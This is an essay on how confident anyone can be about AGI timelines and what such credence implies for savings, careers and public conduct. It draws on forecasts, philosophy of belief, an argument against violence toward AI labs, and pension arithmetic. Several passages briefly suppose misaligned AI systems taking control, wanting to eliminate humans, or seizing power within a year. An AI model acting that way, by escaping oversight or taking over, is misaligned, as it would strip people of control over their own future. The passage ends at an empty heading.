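# Confidence about AI timelines, and whether believing AGI is near implies acting on it

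## What AI timelines are and how confidence in them is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Suppose a programmer says that AGI will probably arrive within five years, and in the same week pays into a pension that she cannot draw for another thirty years. A friend may make the charge of inconsistency, concluding that she does not really believe her forecast or that she is irrational. Some people who expect AGI soon have stopped saving for retirement, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, while others have kept saving.

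An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given milestone. It spreads a person's credence, meaning degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, over the coming years, usually with some left over for "never". The programmer's "probably" covers any credence above 0.5 that AGI will arrive within five years, so we need a more detailed forecast before we can judge her. If her credence is 0.55, she also gives a 45% chance that AGI takes longer than five years or never comes.

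### One forecast, several headlines

Say she spreads her credence like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 15% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

Her most likely year is 2027, provided that no later year gets more than 20%. Her median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is the end of 2029. A journalist could accurately write "AGI most likely in 2027", "even odds of AGI by the end of 2029" or "forecaster bets four to one against AGI in 2027". Her forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that AGI never arrives, and "never" can't be averaged with dates.

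The most likely date for AGI is usually earlier than the median because the probability distribution starts at the present and has a tail that runs on for decades. The tail makes the median later without moving the peak. The difference between the two caused confusion over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Seven months later, they clarified in a note on the web page that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

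Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said at the time that he gave only about a 20% chance to events moving that fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 18 years between the first and last dates show how unsure he is. He also describes a "modal scenario" with AGI in 2031, but he uses "modal" loosely, seemingly to mean typical. He puts 25% on the year and a half to the end of 2027 and another 25% on the seven years after that, so 2031 could be his most likely year only if it held most of that second 25%.

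Some forecasters also report how firmly they hold their estimates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A table like the one above would show the same 30% for a forecaster who expects to give that number again next month and for one who expects to give 15% or 50%.

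### What has to happen by the date

Alexander's milestone is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but other forecasters use different milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says an "Automated Coder" exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. A further milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task and could do all white-collar work. The same forecasters can give these milestones very different odds on the same day. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expected an SAR in 2027 but put only 35–65%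 on reaching the white-collar milestone before 2028.

Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how much time will pass between milestones, so a date for one can't be converted into a date for another by adding a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, holds that once AI can take over AI research, it will quickly build AI that can do everything else. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding is unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check the result, and that the long, messy parts of AI research could lag behind it by many years. Two people who agree that automated coding arrives in 2028 may therefore disagree by twenty years about when AI can do a manager's job.

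Capability is also different from use. Alexander separates the date at which AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date at which it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. One reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten missed this distinction, arguing that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 meant a 25% chance that knowledge-work employment would collapse by the end of that year, and challenged him to bet on it at three to one. Another reader multiplied the two 25% chances to get a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would hold half of those jobs by 2030. That calculation assumes that the two quantities are independent, and it gives a minimum, because AGI in 2028 with a two-year gap would also count, but the result is still far below 25%. For the programmer with the pension, the date at which AI actually does the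 jobs may matter more than the headline date for AGI.

The widest survey of expert opinion in 2026 is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) gave 2047. These dates are for a demanding milestone. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. Respondents also forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist.

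Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who held all of these median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065. Their unconditional median would be around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. This estimate is rough, because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other.

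The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the mathematics results of that summer and autumn, and AI progress was already outpacing one of its near-term forecasts. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

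Most short timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Alexander's figures also assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely can sincerely say AGI is "two years away at the current pace" and still plan for it to take ten.

### Near, catastrophic, open to influence

The charge that someone is inconsistent for believing AGI is near without acting on it often depends on two further beliefs, that AGI will be catastrophic and that one person can do something about it. People who believe AGI is near tend to hold these beliefs too, but a person can hold any of the three without the others.

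Alexander estimates separately when AGI will arrive and what will happen afterward. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population, and a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project drew the same distinction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He thought that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their makers did not intend, would probably be in control by then unless the companies slowed down substantially. His opponent, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, disagreed with him about dates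 and, separately, about how well powerful AIs would treat people.

Evidence about when AGI will arrive doesn't show how much a person can influence the outcome, which needs separate evidence. Alexander thinks that a really good team working on AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), with plenty of computing power and years to work, would lower the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. That is a large effect, but the estimate is for a team inside an AI company. A short timeline can also reduce what outsiders can do. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability, and argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next 6 to 12 months. He wants them to switch to lobbying the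 AI companies or the state of California for a pause.

These beliefs affect different decisions. How soon AGI arrives affects what savings will be worth, and the chance of catastrophe affects whether people will survive to spend them. Neither belief gives the programmer a reason to leave her job for AI safety work unless she also thinks she could make a difference there.

### Opinion in late 2026

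Informed views run from next year to the second half of the century. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Mowshowitz thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, calls himself a moderate. He argues that the competitive culture of the San Francisco labs amplifies every concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes the sceptical case against runaway AI self-improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has medians of 2050 and 2047, later than those of most individuals who publish dates. The extremes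 are closer than the dates suggest, since even Erdil, with his median of 2040, gives about a 20% chance to the next two years or so.

Individuals' timelines have also shifted a great deal. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Wiblin traces the general change of mood to December 2025, when programmers found that new AI agents could finish sizeable projects alone.

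Patel had been a prominent doubter, arguing for a year and a half that models were held back by their weak ability to learn on the job. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, by which he meant AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Part of his evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

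The rest of Patel's case draws on mathematics. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without showing much sign of being able to ask deep new questions, a limit the philosopher Toby Ord had observed in such systems. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs that ability, because the companies want recipes that measurably improve their models, and a machine that works through well-defined problems can find those. The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI research consists of such problems, and Wiblin raised the same doubt about coding. Patel also gives no probability for 2030, so a reader cannot tell whether "expect" means 55% or 90%.

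Three days later Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, a higher bar than Patel's. The summary of an earlier appearance, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, listed his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. It did not specify a milestone, so the exact size of the revision is uncertain, but it is very large on any reading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to METR's findings and to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

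Christiano separately estimated the risk of an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." This wording gives little more than an order of magnitude. Dividing the 10% by his one-third estimate would not show how likely he thinks superintelligence is to seize control, because the one-third estimate assumes no slowdown, while he put the takeover risk at significantly more than 10% if developers continue at full speed without precautions.

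Christiano gives a one-third chance that by then an event will have happened that would upend most people's plans within a year. Well-informed people have moved their own dates by years in a matter of months. How sure should anyone be of such a date, and what does being that sure require of a person in savings, work, or public statements?

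## Whether a credence by itself implies action

Written out as premises, the charge of inconsistency against the programmer with the pension is short:

1. Anyone who believes that AGI is near is disposed to act as if it is near.
2. The programmer does not act as if it is near.
3. So she does not believe it, or she is irrational.

CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, put a gentler version to members of an online forum. CyrilB quoted a writer who thought that working to prevent an AI catastrophe no longer took goodwill toward humanity, only a sense of self-preservation. The post asked readers whether they believed this, whether they were living as if they did, and what such a life would look like.

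Philosophers have defended a link between believing and acting for more than 150 years, but the versions that hold up are too weak to support an accusation against someone who believes AGI is near and doesn't act on it.

### Belief as readiness to act

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain held that belief is "a preparation to act", as the textbook *Introduction to Ethical Studies* puts it. On this view, someone who wants to cross the ice and says it will bear her weight, but won't step onto it, does not believe what she says. Bain set out his theory in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), and a reviewer in *Bain's Psychology* (1860) wondered whether he had pushed it too far when he came to belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, traces the idea from Bain through the American pragmatists Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, and places his own account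 in the same tradition.

The best evidence for the view comes from cases in which a person's speech and conscious judgment suggest one belief and the rest of her behaviour suggests the opposite. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* collects such cases and concludes that philosophers should stop identifying belief with what people consciously judge and should adopt an account based on action.

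Bain's version suits beliefs that a person either has or lacks, but people hold forecasts with varying degrees of confidence. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief, loosely, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In Ramsey's sense, people bet all the time. Anyone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run.

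One of his examples shows how the measurement works. A walker at a crossroads thinks that one of two roads is probably the right one. She can take it at once or first go out of her way to ask somebody. If the wrong road would delay her by an hour and her credence in her chosen road is *p*, her expected delay from not asking is (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes. If she would go at most 15 minutes out of her way to ask, that expected delay equals 15 minutes, so *p* is 0.75. The calculation assumes that whoever she asks knows the way and that she cares only about time.

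Bets allow the same measurement with money. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, gives the standard formula. Take a ticket that pays $1 if *p* is true and nothing otherwise, and let *U* measure how much a person values each thing:

P(*p*) = [*U*(ticket) − *U*($0)] / [*U*($1) − *U*($0)]

If someone values a ticket that pays a dollar if *p* is true two thirds as much as she values a dollar, her credence in *p* is 2/3. If every cent also matters equally to her, she will pay up to about 67 cents for the ticket.

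### The Dutch book

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be willing to either buy or sell such a ticket. He and Ramsey both saw that a person with certain sets of prices would accept bets that together guarantee her a loss. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

Suppose the programmer has a credence of 0.6 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029 and, without noticing the conflict, 0.5 that it won't. She should then consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and $50 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both at those prices, she pays $110 and gets back $100 whether or not AGI arrives in time.

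| | AGI by the end of 2029 | No AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on AGI, bought for $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Ticket against AGI, bought for $50 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

If her credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $90 and collected $100. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her prices obey the rules of probability.

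She could refuse to bet, but her credences would still conflict with each other, because the two tickets together are certain to pay $100 and she values them at $110.

This is a real standard of rationality, but it doesn't help her accuser much. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from someone who gives 0.99 to AGI arriving next year and 0.01 to its not arriving, or from someone with those numbers reversed. Neither the table nor the theorem behind it implies anything about pensions. To show that the programmer is inconsistent in this way, her accuser would need to find two choices in which she valued the same thing differently. If she borrowed heavily because "money won't matter in 2035" and also turned down a holiday to save for 2035, he might be right.

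### Credence without the matching conduct

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against equating credence with betting. They imagine a Zen monk who gazes across a valley, confident that the mountain opposite is Everest and that it isn't K2. He has no preferences, so no bet attracts or repels him. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, any account that makes preferences part of the concept of credence is wrong.

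A common answer is that the monk isn't conceivable, since surely he would rather not be kicked in the shins. Elliott wants to keep a close tie between credence and preference, but he doesn't rely on this answer. He accepts that the monk refutes any theory on which credences are just a person's current preferences, though he doubts that many people ever held such a theory. He thinks the betting formula describes one of the central roles of credence but is not a good definition of it. In his view, almost every formal theory of decision includes something close to the formula.

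I would be a mistake to rest the programmer's defence on the monk, because she plainly has preferences.

 Elliott's weaker tie is enough to make her conduct relevant to what she believes. The difficulty is in reading the conduct.

Ramsey knew that betting measures belief inexactly. People differ in how much an extra dollar matters to them, some enjoy gambling and others hate it, and being offered a bet may change a person's opinion. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) develop the last problem in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Whether someone accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have once offered it, which may differ from her credence now. For example, if a stranger were eager to bet $10,000 against AGI by 2029, the programmer might wonder what the stranger knows.

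A larger problem is that the same act fits many combinations of credence and desire. In the crossroads example, suppose the walker passes a farmhouse where she could have asked the way, a 15-minute detour. If the wrong road would delay her by two and a half hours, she must be at least 90% sure of her way. If it would delay her by only half an hour, she need only be 50% sure, which she already was when she chose the likelier road. An observer who doesn't know how long the delay would be can't tell whether she is 90% sure or only 50% sure.

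Bets on AGI have this problem too. Say the programmer's credence in AGI by the end of 2029 is 0.6, but she expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her if it arrives. She should then pay at most about $43 for the $100 ticket, because a 60% chance of winning $57 at half value balances a 40% chance of losing $43 at full value. Someone with a credence of 0.43 who expects money to keep its value would pay the same.

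Ramsey's own remedy was to measure desires first. Suppose a person prefers a holiday to a new bicycle, but doesn't care whether she gets the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round. Then her credence in heads must be one half. An experimenter can use a proposition like that to work out how much more she wants one thing than another, and then use those values to measure her other credences. The procedure takes a long series of choices, and it assumes that her desires stay the same however the events turn out. A friend who has heard about only one pension payment has far too little information to carry it out.

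### What "acting as if" would mean

Even when we know everything a person wants, she may have good reason not to act as if her belief were true. The philosopher Derek Parfit used a case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and floodwater is rising. Rescuers can block one shaft. All ten miners live if it is the shaft they are in, and otherwise all ten drown. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and nine live. Rescuers who are 80% sure that the miners are in shaft A expect to save eight by blocking it, so they should leave both open, even though that would be a mistake if they knew the miners were in A. They should block A only if they are more than 90% sure.

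The programmer, whose credence is 0.55, is in a similar position. "Acting as if AGI will arrive within five years" means doing what she should do if she were certain of it. At 0.55, her best choice depends on how badly each plan would turn out if AGI arrives by then and if it doesn't, which she can calculate for savings and careers.

The replies to CyrilB show how hard it is to say what people who believe AGI is near would do differently. Nithin Ravi asked what truly living in accordance with such a belief would look like. He tried to make his altruistic decisions with a world close to AGI in mind, but otherwise had to stay sane and get through the day. Ulf Graf, a university teacher, thought the risk was high but would carry on as always, because he loved his job and his time with his family and felt he had nothing more to do before he died. He added that his parents had four houses in a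 Swedish forest, in case of apocalypse. VictorW thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years, since replacing most of the workforce would take 5 to 20 years after AI could automate fully remote jobs.

These answers come from a handful of volunteers, and some may be rationalisations. Graf's answer is still evidence against the first premise, that people who expect AGI soon will live differently. If he would live the same way whether he had three years or forty, an observer can't tell which he expects by watching him teach.

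Conduct can still be evidence of whether someone believes what they say. Its strength depends on how much more often doubters behave that way than sincere believers do. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of doubters and 80% of believers would keep paying into the pension. A friend who was 70% confident that the programmer meant what she said should drop to about 66% after hearing about the payment. The payment is some evidence that she was insincere, but far too little to justify accusing her of it.

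### How belief and conduct come apart

Sometimes, though, a person's conduct doesn't fit her forecast even after allowing for her desires and her uncertainty. Those who make the charge then conclude that she either doesn't believe the forecast or is irrational. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a third possibility. He considers a person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often reacts as if they weren't. Her judgment in the moment differs from her settled dispositions, and it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. A later version of the paper gives a less troubling case. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed. The next two mornings he forgets to allow extra time and drives toward the bridge anyway, but nobody would say he secretly thinks it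 is open.

The oldest explanation for such gaps is weakness of will. The programmer may judge that she ought to change her plans, and want to, but keep putting it off. She would be acting irrationally, but she would still believe that AGI is near.

Another explanation is that her feelings haven't caught up with her belief. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, called this state "alief". It is a bundle of associated images, feelings and urges set off by something in a person's surroundings, and it produces behaviour directly, whereas a belief does so by combining with a desire. One of Gendler's examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe the glass will hold them, but many still tremble. Some philosophers doubt that alief is a separate kind of state, because ordinary beliefs can also be automatic and full of feeling. Either way, the lag is easy to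 recognise in someone who gives even odds to AGI by 2029 and feels no alarm. It is a weaker explanation for signing a mortgage, because the weeks of paperwork leave plenty of time for a considered belief to take over.

A less flattering possibility is that she doesn't hold the belief she professes. In *Belief in Belief*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a man who says he has a dragon in his garage. When a visitor offers to look, the man says the dragon is invisible, and he has another excuse for each further test. To have the excuses ready, some part of him must know the tests would find nothing. He may still sincerely think he believes in the dragon, perhaps because he thinks it virtuous to believe in it. Yudkowsky credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the idea that people can believe in a belief without having it.

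Neil Van Leeuwen, in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that much religious conviction is a different attitude from factual belief. He calls this attitude "religious credence", which has nothing to do with credence in the sense of probability. A factual belief operates in every practical setting, governs a person's other attitudes, and gives way to contrary evidence. People feel that holding a religious credence is right or virtuous, they elaborate on it freely, and special authorities can change it. His subject is religion, but a forecast could come to work like a religious credence in a close community, where a short timeline shows seriousness and everybody revises when a respected figure does. Revising in this way doesn't prove that the forecast is a religious credence, since the opinion of a forecaster with a good record is also evidence.

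These explanations predict different behaviour if someone watches the programmer for longer than one payday:

| If she keeps paying into the pension because of | an observer should expect her to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty | cite the 45% chance of a later date, and change the payment when her forecast or her needs change enough |
| Weakness of will | agree that she ought to change it, and welcome a deadline or a form that a friend has filled in |
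| Alief | feel no urgency day to day, but follow her forecast once she sits down with the figures |
| Belief in belief | have an excuse ready before any predicted event fails to happen, and show no surprise when it fails |
| Something like religious credence | plan around the forecast among people who share it, ignore it at the bank, and hear doubts as disloyalty |

A forecaster who gave 20% to AGI in 2027 can correctly say in advance that a 2027 without AGI won't refute her. It should still lower her credence in short timelines by a definite amount. She should be able to say roughly how much, whereas the man with the dragon has no result in mind that would lower his belief that the dragon exists.

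### Whether believers in catastrophe ought to turn to violence

An uglier version of the charge is that people who really expect AI to kill everyone ought to be attacking the companies that build it, and that since they aren't, they don't expect it. A commenter in *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* argued that for people who put the probability of doom at 1, "any action with a non-zero probability of success is worth pursuing".

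In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. Yudkowsky responded to the attack with an essay against violence, *only law can prevent extinction*. A reader's comment on the essay quoted the criminal complaint as saying that the suspect wrote that if he was going to advocate killing he must "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". He had apparently accepted the charge of inconsistency and applied it to himself.

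The commenter's argument fails even if its premises are granted. If the probability of doom is 1 whatever anyone does, no action has any chance of success. If some actions could help, the case for a given action depends on how much it would change the risk, and a high estimate of the risk doesn't show whether the action would raise or lower it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 90% and thinks that the remaining 10% depends entirely on an international treaty. An attack that halved the chance of a treaty would raise the risk to 95%. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the same point about a rise from 98% to 99%, which would still be a catastrophic loss. The essay predicts that violence would raise the risk by driving cautious people out of AI research and leaving the field to those who tolerate risk.

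Yudkowsky also thinks that violence would not work. He writes that terrorism is "not an instant 'I win' button" that only morality stops people from pressing. He says that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially in states with functioning police, and that factions that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

The evidence for this is moderate. One commenter on the essay, who had reviewed the research, cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Articles about nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Articles about violent protest had no detectable effect (−0.04 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.19 to 0.12). The experiments therefore suggest that violent protest lacks the benefit of peaceful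 protest, but they don't show that violence made people more hostile to the cause. Another commenter objected that the experiments miss the power of intimidation and that few researchers would want to publish a finding that violence works. Both are fair criticisms of the general claim, but they matter less for AI. People who want a halt need many governments to agree on one and keep to it for years, and frightening one company's staff would do little to bring that about.

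Some readers disliked an answer that focused on whether terrorism works, because it seemed to imply that terrorism would be fine if it did. When people asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that, he said no and pointed them to his older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argues there that evolution has made people good at finding noble reasons to seize power or do harm. Someone who concludes that killing a person would serve the greater good should therefore suspect their own reasoning, and more so when the stakes are higher, because high stakes make such reasoning persuasive.

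Many moral theories reach the prohibition more directly, by holding that it is wrong to murder one person to save others. Someone who accepts this can be 90% sure of catastrophe and still refuse to attack anyone, so her refusal is not evidence about her credence. This reply is harder to defend on the moderate view that such prohibitions give way when enough lives are at stake, because human extinction would be the most obvious case. But even the moderate view requires good grounds for thinking that the killing would avert the disaster and that nothing less would. A reply in *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* argues that such clarity about this is extremely unlikely, that anyone who feels it is probably mistaken, and that the harmful side effects follow either way. So for moderates, the moral reply depends partly on the practical one.

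Yudkowsky supports some uses of state force, and critics have accused him of calling for violence himself. In a TIME article he proposed an international agreement against large AI training runs. He later clarified that governments should be willing to destroy a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, even in a nuclear-armed country that had refused to sign. He distinguishes this from private attacks because state force under a known rule is predictable, and people can avoid it by complying. One commenter on his 2026 essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it, citing Parliament's war against Charles I. That doubt about states is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a lone attacker, who gives his victim no rule to comply with. Someone who expects catastrophe and thinks only governments can prevent it is already acting on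 his beliefs if he spends his time trying to persuade them.

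## How a date for AGI changes savings, careers and other plans

The programmer's friend could work out whether the programmer's pension fits her forecast, instead of accusing her of inconsistency. A strong belief that AGI is near changes the best choice for only some people, and a few lines of arithmetic are usually enough to tell whether someone is one of them.

### A dollar for retirement

Suppose she is 35, can draw the pension at 65, and her savings earn 5% a year after inflation. A dollar she saves today will grow to $4.32 by then. Let *q* be the chance that money still has its ordinary value to her when she is 65. Assume for now that in every other future the saved dollar is worth nothing to her, and that a dollar matters equally to her at both ages. The saved dollar then has an expected value of 4.32*q*, compared with 1 for a dollar she spends now. Saving is better than spending if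 4.32*q* is greater than 1, which is true when *q* is above about 23%.

Most people would rather have things sooner, and if she discounts the future by 2% a year, the 4.32 falls to 2.39 and the threshold rises to about 42%. With or without the discount, she can be right to save even if she thinks money will probably have lost its ordinary value by the time she retires.

The next step is to get *q* from a forecast. The simplest way is to assume a constant risk per decade that ordinary conditions end:

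| Risk per decade | *q* after 30 years | Value of a saved dollar | Value with 2% yearly impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 3.15 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 42% | 1.82 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Someone who accepts Nate Soares's 50% risk can consistently stop saving, and someone who accepts the 10% given by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger can consistently save. For someone who isn't impatient to spend, the break-even risk is about 39% per decade, or a little under 5% a year, which is close to the rate of return.

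Someone who thinks 12.5% and 73% are equally likely to be right should save. Her *q* is their average, about 43%, which makes a saved dollar worth 1.84. She would have to be more than 82% sure of the higher risk before it made sense to stop saving, or a little over 50% sure with the 2% impatience.

Few forecasts have the same risk every year, though. The programmer gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If the risk stayed at that level, and money lost its ordinary value as soon as AGI arrived, her *q* would be about one in a thousand. But if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, she may conclude that something is delaying it. If her risk then falls to 2% a year, her *q* is about 29%, and a saved dollar is worth 1.25. Two people with the same median date can therefore both be right to make opposite choices about a pension.

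Whether to pay into a pension depends mostly on the late tail of the forecast, which is the chance that AGI is still far off. One commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted every contribution to a retirement fund, and explained that the late end of the forecast had moved earlier by more than the median had.

The same test can be applied to published forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert views, AGI has a roughly 48% chance of arriving by 2056, when a person who is 35 today turns 65. Even if AGI made money worthless on the day it arrived, *q* would be about 52% and saving would clearly be worthwhile. The case for saving is less clear on Scott Alexander's figures. He leaves a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or never, so the chance of no AGI by 2056 must be lower still. But he also gives even odds that AI will take more than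 ten years after AGI to do half of knowledge-work jobs, so money could keep its ordinary value for some time.

A dollar matters more at 65 to anyone who might have no other income then, because the first few dollars of a pension buy food and heating. The answer is therefore not all or nothing, as it would be if a dollar mattered equally at both ages. Suppose each doubling of her spending does her the same amount of good, and she is dividing a fixed sum between two equally long periods of life. She should then keep *q*/(1 + *q*) of it for the later period, which is half when *q* is 1 and a ninth when *q* is 12.5%. So at Soares's level of risk she should cut her retirement saving by more than three quarters, but stop completely only if she has something else to live on, such as a state pension.

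Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a rule that is easier to remember, which is to multiply what you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. This gives 12.5% of normal saving at the higher risk and 73% at the lower one, while the formula above gives 22% and 84%. The differences are small compared with anyone's uncertainty about *q*.

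### Extinction, abundance and unemployment

All of this assumes that savings will be worthless unless ordinary conditions continue. John-Clark Levin makes the same assumption in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), where he advises readers who expect AGI within a decade to "take the Italy trip". If AGI goes well, they will be so rich that today's savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. Levin concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050. Elon Musk relies on the optimistic half of this argument when he says that AI and robots will make retirement savings irrelevant. Fortune (2026) covered his view and cited a survey in which fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. The rest would have little to fall back on if Musk turned out to be wrong.

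The argument leaves out futures in which AI takes people's jobs and nobody replaces their wages. Go back to the person whose *q* is 12.5%. Suppose she also gives a 5% chance to a world in which wages have vanished and a saved dollar matters five times as much as usual. A dollar saved today is now worth

(0.125 + 0.05 × 5) × 4.32 = 1.62

and saving pays again. A chance of just over 2% would have been enough to tip the balance. If she is impatient by 2% a year, she needs a chance of about 6%.

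The factor of five is made up for illustration, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt, and it explains why people who agree on a date can disagree about money:

| If AGI leads to | a saved dollar is worth | so expecting it is a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | nothing | spend now |
| Abundance that everyone shares | little | spend now |
| Mass unemployment, while savers keep their property | much more than usual | save |
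| Mass unemployment, while savers lose their property | nothing | spend now |

In the comments on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a reader called Eli objected to spending money on a trip to Italy instead of investing it. If $1,000 could become $1 million by 2040, Eli would rather have the million, and what people have invested when growth takes off might even determine their share of the resources of space. Levin was doubtful, arguing that prices will change so much that nobody can say what future money will buy, that people with plenty will run out of time before they run out of money, and that governments will probably restrict what capital can buy. Levin also argued that Eli's scenario requires power to be concentrated enough to shut out billions of people for good, but not enough for the biggest owners to dispossess someone who put $7,500 into Nvidia instead of going to Italy.

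That is a good argument against saving in the hope of owning a galaxy, but a weaker one against saving as ordinary insurance. A few years' living costs could matter enormously during one bad decade, and property rights would only have to last through that decade. Eli and Levin did agree that people in their twenties and thirties shouldn't save for a retirement in a world like that of 2026.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces human labour will make capital more important and give society less reason to care about people. It counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. A pension depends on somebody else keeping a promise, so it protects its owner less well against that future than a factory would.

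### When everyone saves for the same reason

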